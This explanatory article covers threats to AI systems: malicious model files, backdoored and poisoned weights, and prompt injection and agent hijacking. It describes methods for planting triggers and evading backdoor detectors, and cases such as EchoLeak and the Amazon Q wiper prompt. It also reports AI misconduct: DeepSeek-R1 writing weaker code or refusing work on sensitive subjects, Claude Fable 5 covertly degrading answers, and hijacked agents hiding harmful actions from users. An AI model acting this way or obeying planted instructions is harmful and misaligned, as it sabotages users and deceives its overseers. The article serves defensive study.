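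Qin and colleagues both built DITTO and chose the files used to test it, and the harmless files were not a random sample. Hugging Face had no scan result for most of them. It had labelled another 21, from popular repositories, "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected these by hand and found that all 21 were harmless. A scanner's false-positive rate on ordinary uploads could be quite different from its rate on these files.

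Results also vary between studies. Ali and Case report that Fickling detected only two of their 84 malicious files, while Qin and colleagues report that it missed about 1% of theirs, even though most of their malicious files came from the same collection. Ali and Case say that Fickling failed to open many of the files, so the difference may come from how each team ran it or counted the files it could not open. Anyone choosing a scanner should test it on the kinds of file they use.

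A scanner can also label a malicious file correctly without detecting what makes it malicious. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited their six vulnerabilities, and some harmless ones. A scanner from the security company JFrog correctly labelled a malicious Lambda layer "Unsafe", but it gave the same label to a Lambda layer that did nothing, and reported that the layer contained malicious code. It was probably detecting the presence of a Lambda layer rather than what the layer did. A scanner from another company, Protect AI, flagged two harmless Lambda layers as suspicious and passed one that opened a command shell.

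Hugging Face's site labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" overall because none of the scanners could read the format. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and the site counted these results as safe. An analyst who relies on a label therefore needs to know which scanner produced it, whether that scanner supports the format, and which part of the file it flagged.

### Why most alarms are false

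Malicious files are so rare that even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 91 of 705,000 models are malicious, as in the MalHug study, and that a scanner catches all of them but also flags 1% of harmless files. It will raise about 7,050 false alarms, so only 91 of its roughly 7,140 alarms, or 1.3%, will be real. For half of its alarms to be real, the scanner could flag no more than about one in 7,700 harmless files.

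In a very similar measurement by Ali and Case, static scanners flagged 565 of 10,000 models, but only eight of those, or 1.4%, were malicious. An "unsafe" label from such a scanner is a reason to inspect the file, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

MalHug found 91 malicious files, but Zhao and colleagues had no complete list to check it against, so nobody knows how many it missed. Even if there were ten times as many, the number of false alarms would hardly change, and a scanner that caught all 910 would still be wrong in almost nine out of ten alarms.

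ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but this test was too small to show that it would raise few on a whole site. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 1% has about an 8% chance (0.99²⁵²) of raising no false alarms on 252 harmless files. Ali and Case recommend combining a static scanner with an isolated run. If each flagged 1% of harmless files, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only about 70 of the 705,000. But requiring both to flag a file would miss a payload that stays inactive during the isolated run.

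### Were there real victims?

Evidence of malicious uploads in 2025 and 2026 is much stronger than evidence that they harmed people. The largest case by downloads was a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The security company HiddenLayer found it on 7 May 2026 (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The page had instructions to run a script, which downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours.

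That figure is a poor guide to the number of victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated it to make the page look trustworthy. None of the three accounts gives the number of infected computers. The harmful code was in a separate script, so storing the weights as safetensors would have made no difference. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it and change every password stored on it.

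The GGUF Trojan case has the same gap. Düzgün found five malicious repositories among 3.27 million, with 2,428 downloads in total, but iXBT doesn't report how many infections resulted. Some downloads may have come from scanners or researchers, and ordinary users had to run the suggested command before the Trojan started. Some may well have run it, since it came from a model they had chosen to install, but there is no confirmed victim.

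Other campaigns have used Hugging Face without a malicious model. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a fake antivirus app that downloaded its harmful part from a Hugging Face repository. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that in late November 2026, attackers put up at least 3,501 pages on Hugging Face advertising cheats for the game Roblox. The pages led visitors to another website, which tricked them into installing a password stealer. Hugging Face only hosted material in these cases, so an analyst who recorded them as attacks by AI models would be wrong about how they worked.

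### Test uploads and intent

Many of the uploads that scanners catch are probably from researchers testing the scanners. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, 33 have names containing "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution), and 35 had no downloads. A single account uploaded nine of them. The total of 41 therefore reflects how actively people test Hugging Face's defences as well as how often criminals use the site.

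Under NIST's usual definition, which requires harmful intent, a file that only prints a message to prove it can run code is not malware. A definition based only on what software does would include many more of these files. That broader definition has some merit for public files, because a stranger who opens one has not agreed to run its code. The most-downloaded of the 41 models (192 downloads) had "bypass-poc" in its name, ran commands, and connected to an outside computer.

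Analysts label proof-of-concept files differently. Zhao and colleagues put them in a separate category after reading the code. Ali and Case call all 41 models malicious but describe only two as "real-world malware". Qin and colleagues count harmless demonstrations as malicious. When they tried GPT-4.1-nano as DITTO's judge, it passed 24 files that they describe as "obvious proof-of-concepts", which they counted as false negatives.

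These choices affect how accurate a scanner appears. Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful and one had no payload. If an analyst does not consider those 24 files malicious, ModelShield's miss rate falls from 44% (37 of 84 files) to 22% (13 of 60).

An uploader's stated purpose is weak evidence, because a criminal can also label a model "research". Zhao and colleagues found ten models from one account that were labelled "for research use" and carried a warning not to download them, but whose reverse shells still connected to outside servers. The payload's behaviour is better evidence, though it may not establish the purpose, because a researcher can open a reverse shell to her own computer. It is safer to record behaviour and purpose separately, for example as "opens a reverse shell, purpose unknown". Someone deciding whether to open the file needs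 to know only the behaviour, but anyone who counts attacks or accuses the uploader also needs evidence of the purpose.

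## Can a model's weights themselves be malicious?

Someone can train a model's weights to harm its users, even though a file of weights contains no instructions for the computer to run. Researchers call such weights backdoored. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a phrase, appears in the prompt.

Suppose an attacker wants to break into a bank whose programmers use a free coding model. The bank calls its new website "Project Heron", and its programmers put that name in most of their prompts. The attacker trains the model further on pairs of exercises. One exercise in each pair asks for a login page and gives a safe page as the answer. The other makes the same request but adds the words "Project Heron", and the answer is a page that also accepts a password known to the attacker.

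Training changes the weights a little after each example to make the given answer more likely. The two prompts differ only in the name, so the weights can fit both answers only if the output depends on the name. The attacker then publishes the result as an improved version of the model. It writes safe login pages for other users but gives the bank one that the attacker can bypass.

The safe exercises keep the harmful behaviour from spreading to other prompts, where somebody would probably notice it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to make about 800 backdoored models for testing detection tools. The models' triggers included a single word, a slangy writing style and the mention of a famous person.

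*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by several short strings scattered through a conversation, and others triggered by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A company could thoroughly test a downloaded model that has a fine-tuning trigger, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

### Why scanners and ordinary tests miss backdoors

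A static scanner looks for dangerous functions in a file, and the bank's model has none. Running the model in isolation doesn't help either, because the altered model has the same layers and number of weights as the original and so makes the same requests to the operating system. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats malware in model files and poisoned weights as separate threats, and recommends malware scanners only for the first.

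Comparing the file with the original publisher's copy would show that someone had changed it. But this check fails if the publisher planted the backdoor or trained the model on data that an attacker had poisoned.

Safety tests mostly ask a model for harmful things and check whether it refuses. The bank's programmers ask for an ordinary login page, so refusal is irrelevant. A test of code quality could reveal the flaw, but only if its prompts contained the trigger. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One small model studied in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases. A tester who tried a million of these at random would almost certainly miss a four-token trigger.

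### From image classifiers to "sleeper agents"

*You Are the Trigger* credits Geigel (2013) with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network's weights. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces later work from BadNets, an attack on image classifiers, to attacks on text classifiers. The text attacks first used particular words as triggers, and later used writing styles and sentence structures. In language models, backdoors could do much more than cause a wrong label. Researchers built backdoors that made a model fulfil any harmful request containing the trigger, or write code that an attacker could exploit.

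The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024). According to Microsoft, it showed that a model could misbehave only when a specific trigger appeared, and that a range of safety training methods failed to remove this backdoor. A company that adopts someone else's model therefore cannot assume that its own safety training will remove a backdoor.

### How few poisoned documents are enough?

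An attacker may not need access to the model, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of that text, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

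The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise.

With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter models. An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of that training data would need 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

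Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

The bank's attacker might need more than 250 documents, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn and more complex ones may take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

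Still, the result affects how analysts should assign blame. If an outsider can plant a backdoor by publishing web pages, the developer who releases the weights may know nothing about it, so even a backdoor proven to be deliberate may not be the developer's work.

### Searching for a trigger

Microsoft's scanner looks for three signs of a backdoor. When a trigger appears, a backdoored model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the model's output often becomes much more predictable. Backdoored models also tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and prompting them with the special markers that normally separate chat turns can make them reproduce parts of those examples. Finally, part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner collects text the model has memorised, tests fragments for these signs and produces a ranked list of likely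 triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Insecure code can take many forms, so the scanner might well miss the bank's backdoor.

The scanner also depends on the model revealing its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The test covered one unusual backdoor and did not evaluate the whole scanner, but a trigger based on style or subject may leave no particular phrase to find.

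Hughes and colleagues gave the defender less help than many earlier studies did. Their defender had the weights and knew what kind of behaviour to worry about, but had no training data or clean copy for comparison. Their simplest method was to insert about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and see which produced the bad behaviour most often. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but they had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. The bank's staff would not know to include "Project Heron", although trying single words could still help if "Heron" alone activated the backdoor.

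They also tried three methods that automatically search for a string that produces the bad behaviour. None recovered a planted trigger, and the methods found only general jailbreaks instead. An analyst who finds a strange phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests may therefore have found an ordinary weakness that nobody planted. Hughes and colleagues report that jailbreaks and backdoors work differently inside a model, which can help analysts tell them apart.

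Researchers who built backdoored models found that many of them also became easy to jailbreak in general, and they suggest treating this as a warning sign. It is weak evidence by itself, because poor refusal training also makes models easy to jailbreak. For example, Tenable easily jailbroke DeepSeek's R1, and that did not suggest a backdoor.

Khilar's method examines a suspect model without running it. It compares the model's weights with those of the model it came from and ranks tokens by how much the changes affect them. It uses a few clean fine-tuned models to establish which changes are normal. In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong guess about the capital of Peru. The method ranked "ledger" first among all 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, its top candidate was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors.

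An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoors with a penalty for leaving the trace the method detects, the method found none of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The method also needs a trusted original, and the results provide little evidence about models with much more than a billion parameters. Khilar cites an earlier technique that, unlike this method, runs the model, and it found 36 of 41 backdoors with no false alarms.

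There may be no way to detect every backdoor. Khilar summarises proofs that an attacker can build certain neural networks with backdoors that no efficient examination of the weights will reveal. These proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors planted through ordinary training. Researchers planted the backdoors in all these experiments, and nobody knows whether criminals' backdoors would be easier or harder to find.

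Finding a trigger does not remove the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these signals did not control the model's response. Khilar restored every weight the method examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. For the bank, the safest remedy is to replace the model and review the code it has already written.

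### Are backdoored weights malware?

The bank's model meets most of NIST's usual definition of malware, since someone intended it to do unauthorised harm. It is unclear whether weights are "software or firmware", as the definition requires. They are numbers that a separate program multiplies, which suggests that they are data. But they also determine what that program produces, much as the list of layers in a Keras file could determine which function Keras called.

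A model's weights produce only text, so an attacker can't use a login page the model wrote to break into a bank's systems until a programmer, or an agent working without review, puts the page online.

"Backdoored weights" is the more useful label, because "malware" would lead most security teams to run a file scanner and trust its result. The label also leaves open how to record the problem, and NVIDIA has suggested that poisoned weights may merit a CVE identifier. In other respects, the bank should respond as it would to malware, by ceasing to use the file, warning others who downloaded it and looking for damage.

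A planted trigger is not always malicious. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a public model with a harmless backdoor that its developers planted during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Microsoft also mentions triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to help identify their models. To call weights malicious, an analyst needs evidence that the hidden behaviour was meant to cause harm.

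### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on the full 671-billion-parameter model. CrowdStrike ran the public weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

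The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They combined each task with 121 versions of a system prompt, some of which included details irrelevant to the task, such as that the code was for a bank in Taiwan or a group run by Uyghurs. They sent each of the 6,050 combinations to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also scored, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

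*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no added details, compared with 16% for a Western model with public weights. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred. Relative to the 19% baseline, that is a 43% increase. CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%", and part of the difference may come from rounding, because a baseline of 18.5% would give 47%. A reader who sees only "50%" could easily think half of R1's code was vulnerable.

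When CrowdStrike asked R1 for payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, the code contained secret values and was not valid in the requested language, yet the answer included a claim that it followed "PayPal's best practices". Without the reference to Tibet, the code was secure. In a later test with several sensitive terms, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group with a working sign-up form but no control over who could open the administrator's page. When the test was repeated, the websites always had severe flaws, while those for a football fan club had milder ones.

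Uren suspects CrowdStrike singled out its worst result. The Tibetan control system is a very specific case, and CrowdStrike did not give rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. Uren assumes those rates were lower.

A rough calculation supports this criticism. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, and the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a rise this large about 1.4% of the time. One or two such rises would be unsurprising among 120 comparisons with the baseline (120 × 0.014 ≈ 1.7).

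CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several details, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. This pattern is better evidence because chance would be less likely to produce effects for several politically sensitive subjects. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. The effect is probably real, but the published figures do not show how large it usually is.

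### Why "kill switch" is misleading

R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it planned the code in detail and then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch". The word "intrinsic" is reasonable, since the researchers ran the weights without outside filters.

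A kill switch, however, normally lets someone shut down a system that is already working. No outside party triggers R1's refusals, and each one stops only a single answer. Code that R1 has already written keeps running, and the same request may succeed on the next attempt, as it did 55% of the time overall. Calling these refusals a kill switch could make a company think that DeepSeek can turn off the company's software from China, and the study contains no evidence of that.

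R1 is refusing a request, as a chatbot does when someone asks for a keylogger, but for a political reason. This can still be unfair to the people it affects, but they can see the refusal and use another model, whereas someone who receives insecure code may put it online without knowing that anything is wrong.

### Backdoor, side effect or ordinary error?

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to establish the cause of the insecure code, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to produce it. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to follow that rule may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which may then have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of effect, where training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere, emergent misalignment.

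Darin LaHood, a US congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren thinks the technical findings do not entirely justify his conclusion. They show that R1's code varied with the subject, which could happen even without a plan to harm anyone.

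Microsoft likewise warns that either malicious changes or "benign failures" can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. The table shows evidence that could help tell the possible causes apart.

| Evidence | Deliberate backdoor | Side effect of training | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Examples that pair the trigger with bad code | Examples that teach a negative view of the subject | Nothing that links the subject to bad code |
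| What sets it off | Often a precise phrase | A broad subject, in many wordings | Any prompt, at about the same rate |
| Who benefits | Often someone who knows about the flaw in advance | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |

Training records are the strongest evidence. An investigator who has them can look for poisoned examples and, if the model is small enough, retrain it without those examples. But an attacker may have deleted the records, and poisoned examples from the web may not reveal who wrote them.

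A precise trigger is a less reliable sign of a backdoor. Souly and colleagues built backdoors that mostly ignored phrases resembling the trigger, but Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often worked. An attacker can also use a whole subject as the trigger, as Hughes and colleagues did, and the resulting behavior would look much like an unintended side effect.

The flaw itself most clearly shows whether someone benefits from it. The bank's login page accepts a password that only the attacker knows, which is hard to explain as a mistake. CrowdStrike, however, describes a mixture of common flaws that any attacker could use. China's government might still gain from weak software in Tibetan or Uyghur organisations, but this possible motive is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

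R1's behaviour fits a side effect better than a deliberate backdoor. It appears with several subjects, the flaws vary, and nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable, whereas the backdoors in Khilar's experiments usually worked almost every time. Sabotage is still possible, because an attacker might accept a lower success rate to avoid suspicion. An analyst can accurately report that R1 wrote vulnerable code more often in tests that mentioned certain subjects and that the cause is unknown.

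Companies can reduce the risk without knowing the cause. CrowdStrike advises them to test a coding model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks may not include the words that affect the model. The bank might discover the backdoor in its model this way, since the bank's prompts contain "Project Heron".

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, critics accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" because its new model, Claude Fable 5, gave weaker help with certain AI research without telling the user. The intent is much easier to establish here than with R1, because Anthropic had described the behaviour in its system card, a 319-page safety report published with the model.

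In the original system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it had added measures to limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing the most advanced language models (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). According to *Behold Mythos!*, the card's listed methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the card also said users would not see these measures, and that Anthropic estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

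Anthropic apologised within a day or so of the release and replaced the measures. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that the original measures involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". In Anthropic's own apps, such requests now go to an older model and the user receives a notice. Developers who connect directly to Fable 5 receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to answer.

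The first version resembled the bank's backdoor in that Anthropic built it on purpose and it responded to particular subjects in a way the user would not want and could not see. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but it also competes with some of the people whose work it was limiting. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but accepting that ban is not the same as consenting to deliberately weakened answers. Classifier errors could also have affected permitted work.

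"Malware" would still be the wrong word, because the sources describe less effective help and give no sign that Fable 5 planted security flaws or gave anyone access to a user's computer. Anthropic also applied the limits while the model was running, so they were not simply part of the weights. Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, a version for selected partners, so someone who inspected those weights might have found nothing unusual.

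"Secret" is only partly accurate. Anthropic disclosed the policy in a paragraph of the system card, which is how the critics learned of the limits, but it hid each use of the policy. A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it.

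## What changes when an outsider plants instructions for an AI agent?

In a jailbreak, a user gets past the rules that a model's developer set. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions into material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model then acts against its user. The user has asked for nothing harmful and may never find out what happened. Prompt injection against an AI agent is also called agent hijacking.

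*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts by the programmer who coined the term, includes a 2024 post arguing that people should not confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted instructions and send both to the model together. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. His definition also covers attacks by an application's own user, such as one who makes a translation app answer like a pirate, but his main concern is outsiders.

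The distinction matters for choosing defences. A filter trained on jailbreaks looks for requests for harmful content, so it may miss a planted instruction to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. That instruction is an attack only because an outsider wrote it, since a user could have good reasons to give the same one.

Willison also argued that prompt injection was far more serious than jailbreaking, because the most common result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. That comparison is weaker now that models are better at programming, but the two still differ in who attacks whom.

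Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap. Some products keep part of their safeguards in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt by injection has also jailbroken the product. An outsider can also use jailbreaking techniques to get planted instructions past a filter.

### The four questions for a hijacked agent

Suppose a user asks an agent with access to her mailbox to compare some hotels. One hotel's web page contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to find messages about password resets and forward them to a stranger. The agent forwards them and then recommends a hotel.

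| Question | The hijacked mail agent | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act for harm to occur? | The outsider, who writes the page; the user only sets an ordinary task | Malware |
| Whose wishes does it defy? | Those of the user, and of the developer too | Malware |
| What actually executes? | The model's ordinary arithmetic, then the agent's own mail tool | A jailbreak at first |
| Did someone build the harmful function in on purpose? | Nobody built it into the agent, but the outsider wrote the instructions on purpose | A jailbreak for the agent, malware for the page |

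The victim's position is the same as with malware, but a malware scan of her computer would find nothing, because the agent and its mail tool are working software she chose to install. The evidence is in the web page and in the agent's record of what it read and did. Removing the agent would stop the attack, and so would requiring it to ask her before sending mail.

An agent's access to tools determines whether hidden instructions cause a nuisance or a theft. Tenable's researchers had to repair R1's keylogger by hand, but the mail agent's software carries out the model's output immediately, so the harm doesn't require a willing human. The same hidden text could do little in a translation app with no access to a mailbox.

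Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's "Rule of Two", which he discusses in the same series, also covers changes an agent can make, such as deleting files. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The mail agent has all three properties.

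### Why models follow planted text

A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the hotel's page as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model learns to give some parts more authority only through training, and it can get this wrong.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines such mistakes (summarised in Willison, 2026). Models seem to judge who wrote a text partly by its style, so they can give too much authority to text that resembles their own reasoning. Willison reports that when the researchers reworded attacks so that the style no longer matched, average success fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have seen little difference. One of their examples is a jailbreak in which a user wants instructions for making a drug. A user can therefore exploit the same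 weakness against the developer that an outsider can exploit against the user.

Filters have not solved the problem. *The Attacker Moves Second*, another paper Willison describes, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting the attacks to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" in October 2025, when the company released a browser with a built-in agent.

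### The agent hijacking competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in hijacking AI agents, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 leading models tested, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all had models in the contest, co-wrote the paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues.

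In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task and an attacker could insert text in one place. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled a marketing email in the inbox and had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also judged whether the agent's final answer concealed the action, because many users read only that answer.

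Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often agents did something harmful, because an agent that took the harmful action and then told the user about it usually counted as having resisted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of these also counted as concealed from the user.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could look at an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the judged ones. The choice between these rates affects any comparison with a jailbreak test that judges every answer.

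Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. The participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger sending an email has neither advantage, but can send many emails. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, at least one of 200 would succeed about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

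Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, but none of the attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a common weakness in how models learn to follow instructions, and recommend limiting what agents can do as well as training the models.

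The models date from 2025, and the organisers had switched off extended reasoning for most of them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. It has since opened a challenge against agents as companies deploy them. That should provide better evidence about finished products, which may have filters and permission checks that the first contest did not test.

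### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a CVE

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee one email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published the attack, which it named EchoLeak, on 11 June.

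Copilot searches an employee's mail and files for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. If the attacker's email was among them, the model read its instructions too. The instructions made the model collect confidential information from elsewhere in the prompt and write it into the web address of an image. The employee's software then tried to load the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

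Microsoft had several defences against this. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack evaded a classifier built to detect prompt injections, avoided the removal of outside links by writing its link in a different format, and reached the attacker through a Microsoft Teams address that Copilot was allowed to contact. Most of these weaknesses were in the application around the model, so Microsoft could close the route without retraining the model, for example by no longer loading such images.

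EchoLeak breached confidentiality by letting someone who could only send a company an email read its internal documents. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports Aim Labs' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to connect with privileged data. Retrieving the documents was legitimate because the employee was entitled to see them, but the violation occurred when an outsider's text controlled where they went.

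EchoLeak received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces the official description in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025): an unauthorised attacker could "disclose information over a network". Because this description does not depend on whether the model's answer was offensive or dangerous, EchoLeak is much easier to count as a vulnerability than a plain jailbreak.

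Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, as they did Tenable's keylogger. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, meaning that the product it targeted was in real use. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

An investigator might have trouble finding a real attack of this kind. Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring software might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

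### Can plain text be malware?

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in Amazon's build system had more permissions than it needed, and the attacker used it to change the product's public source code. Amazon then released the malicious code to customers in version 1.84.0.

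AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the addition included instructions in English for the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, presented as a system cleanup. The code was supposed to start when the programmer opened the editor and pass the instructions to Amazon's command-line agent. A syntax error prevented this, according to the CVE description in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. Amazon reports no damage to any customer's systems.

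SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations. That is the total since the product first appeared, so it does not show how many people received the altered version.

One argument for calling planted instructions malware is that programs are often plain text. A Python script does nothing until an interpreter runs it, and an agent with a command line can carry out English in much the same way. If someone writes a sentence to make an agent delete a stranger's files, the intent and the damage are the same as with an ordinary destructive program.

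Planted instructions are much less dependable than a program, though. The agent may refuse or ignore them, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. The instructions also do nothing unless an agent reads them. NIST's usual definition of malware requires software or firmware, and a sentence on a web page is hard to describe as either.

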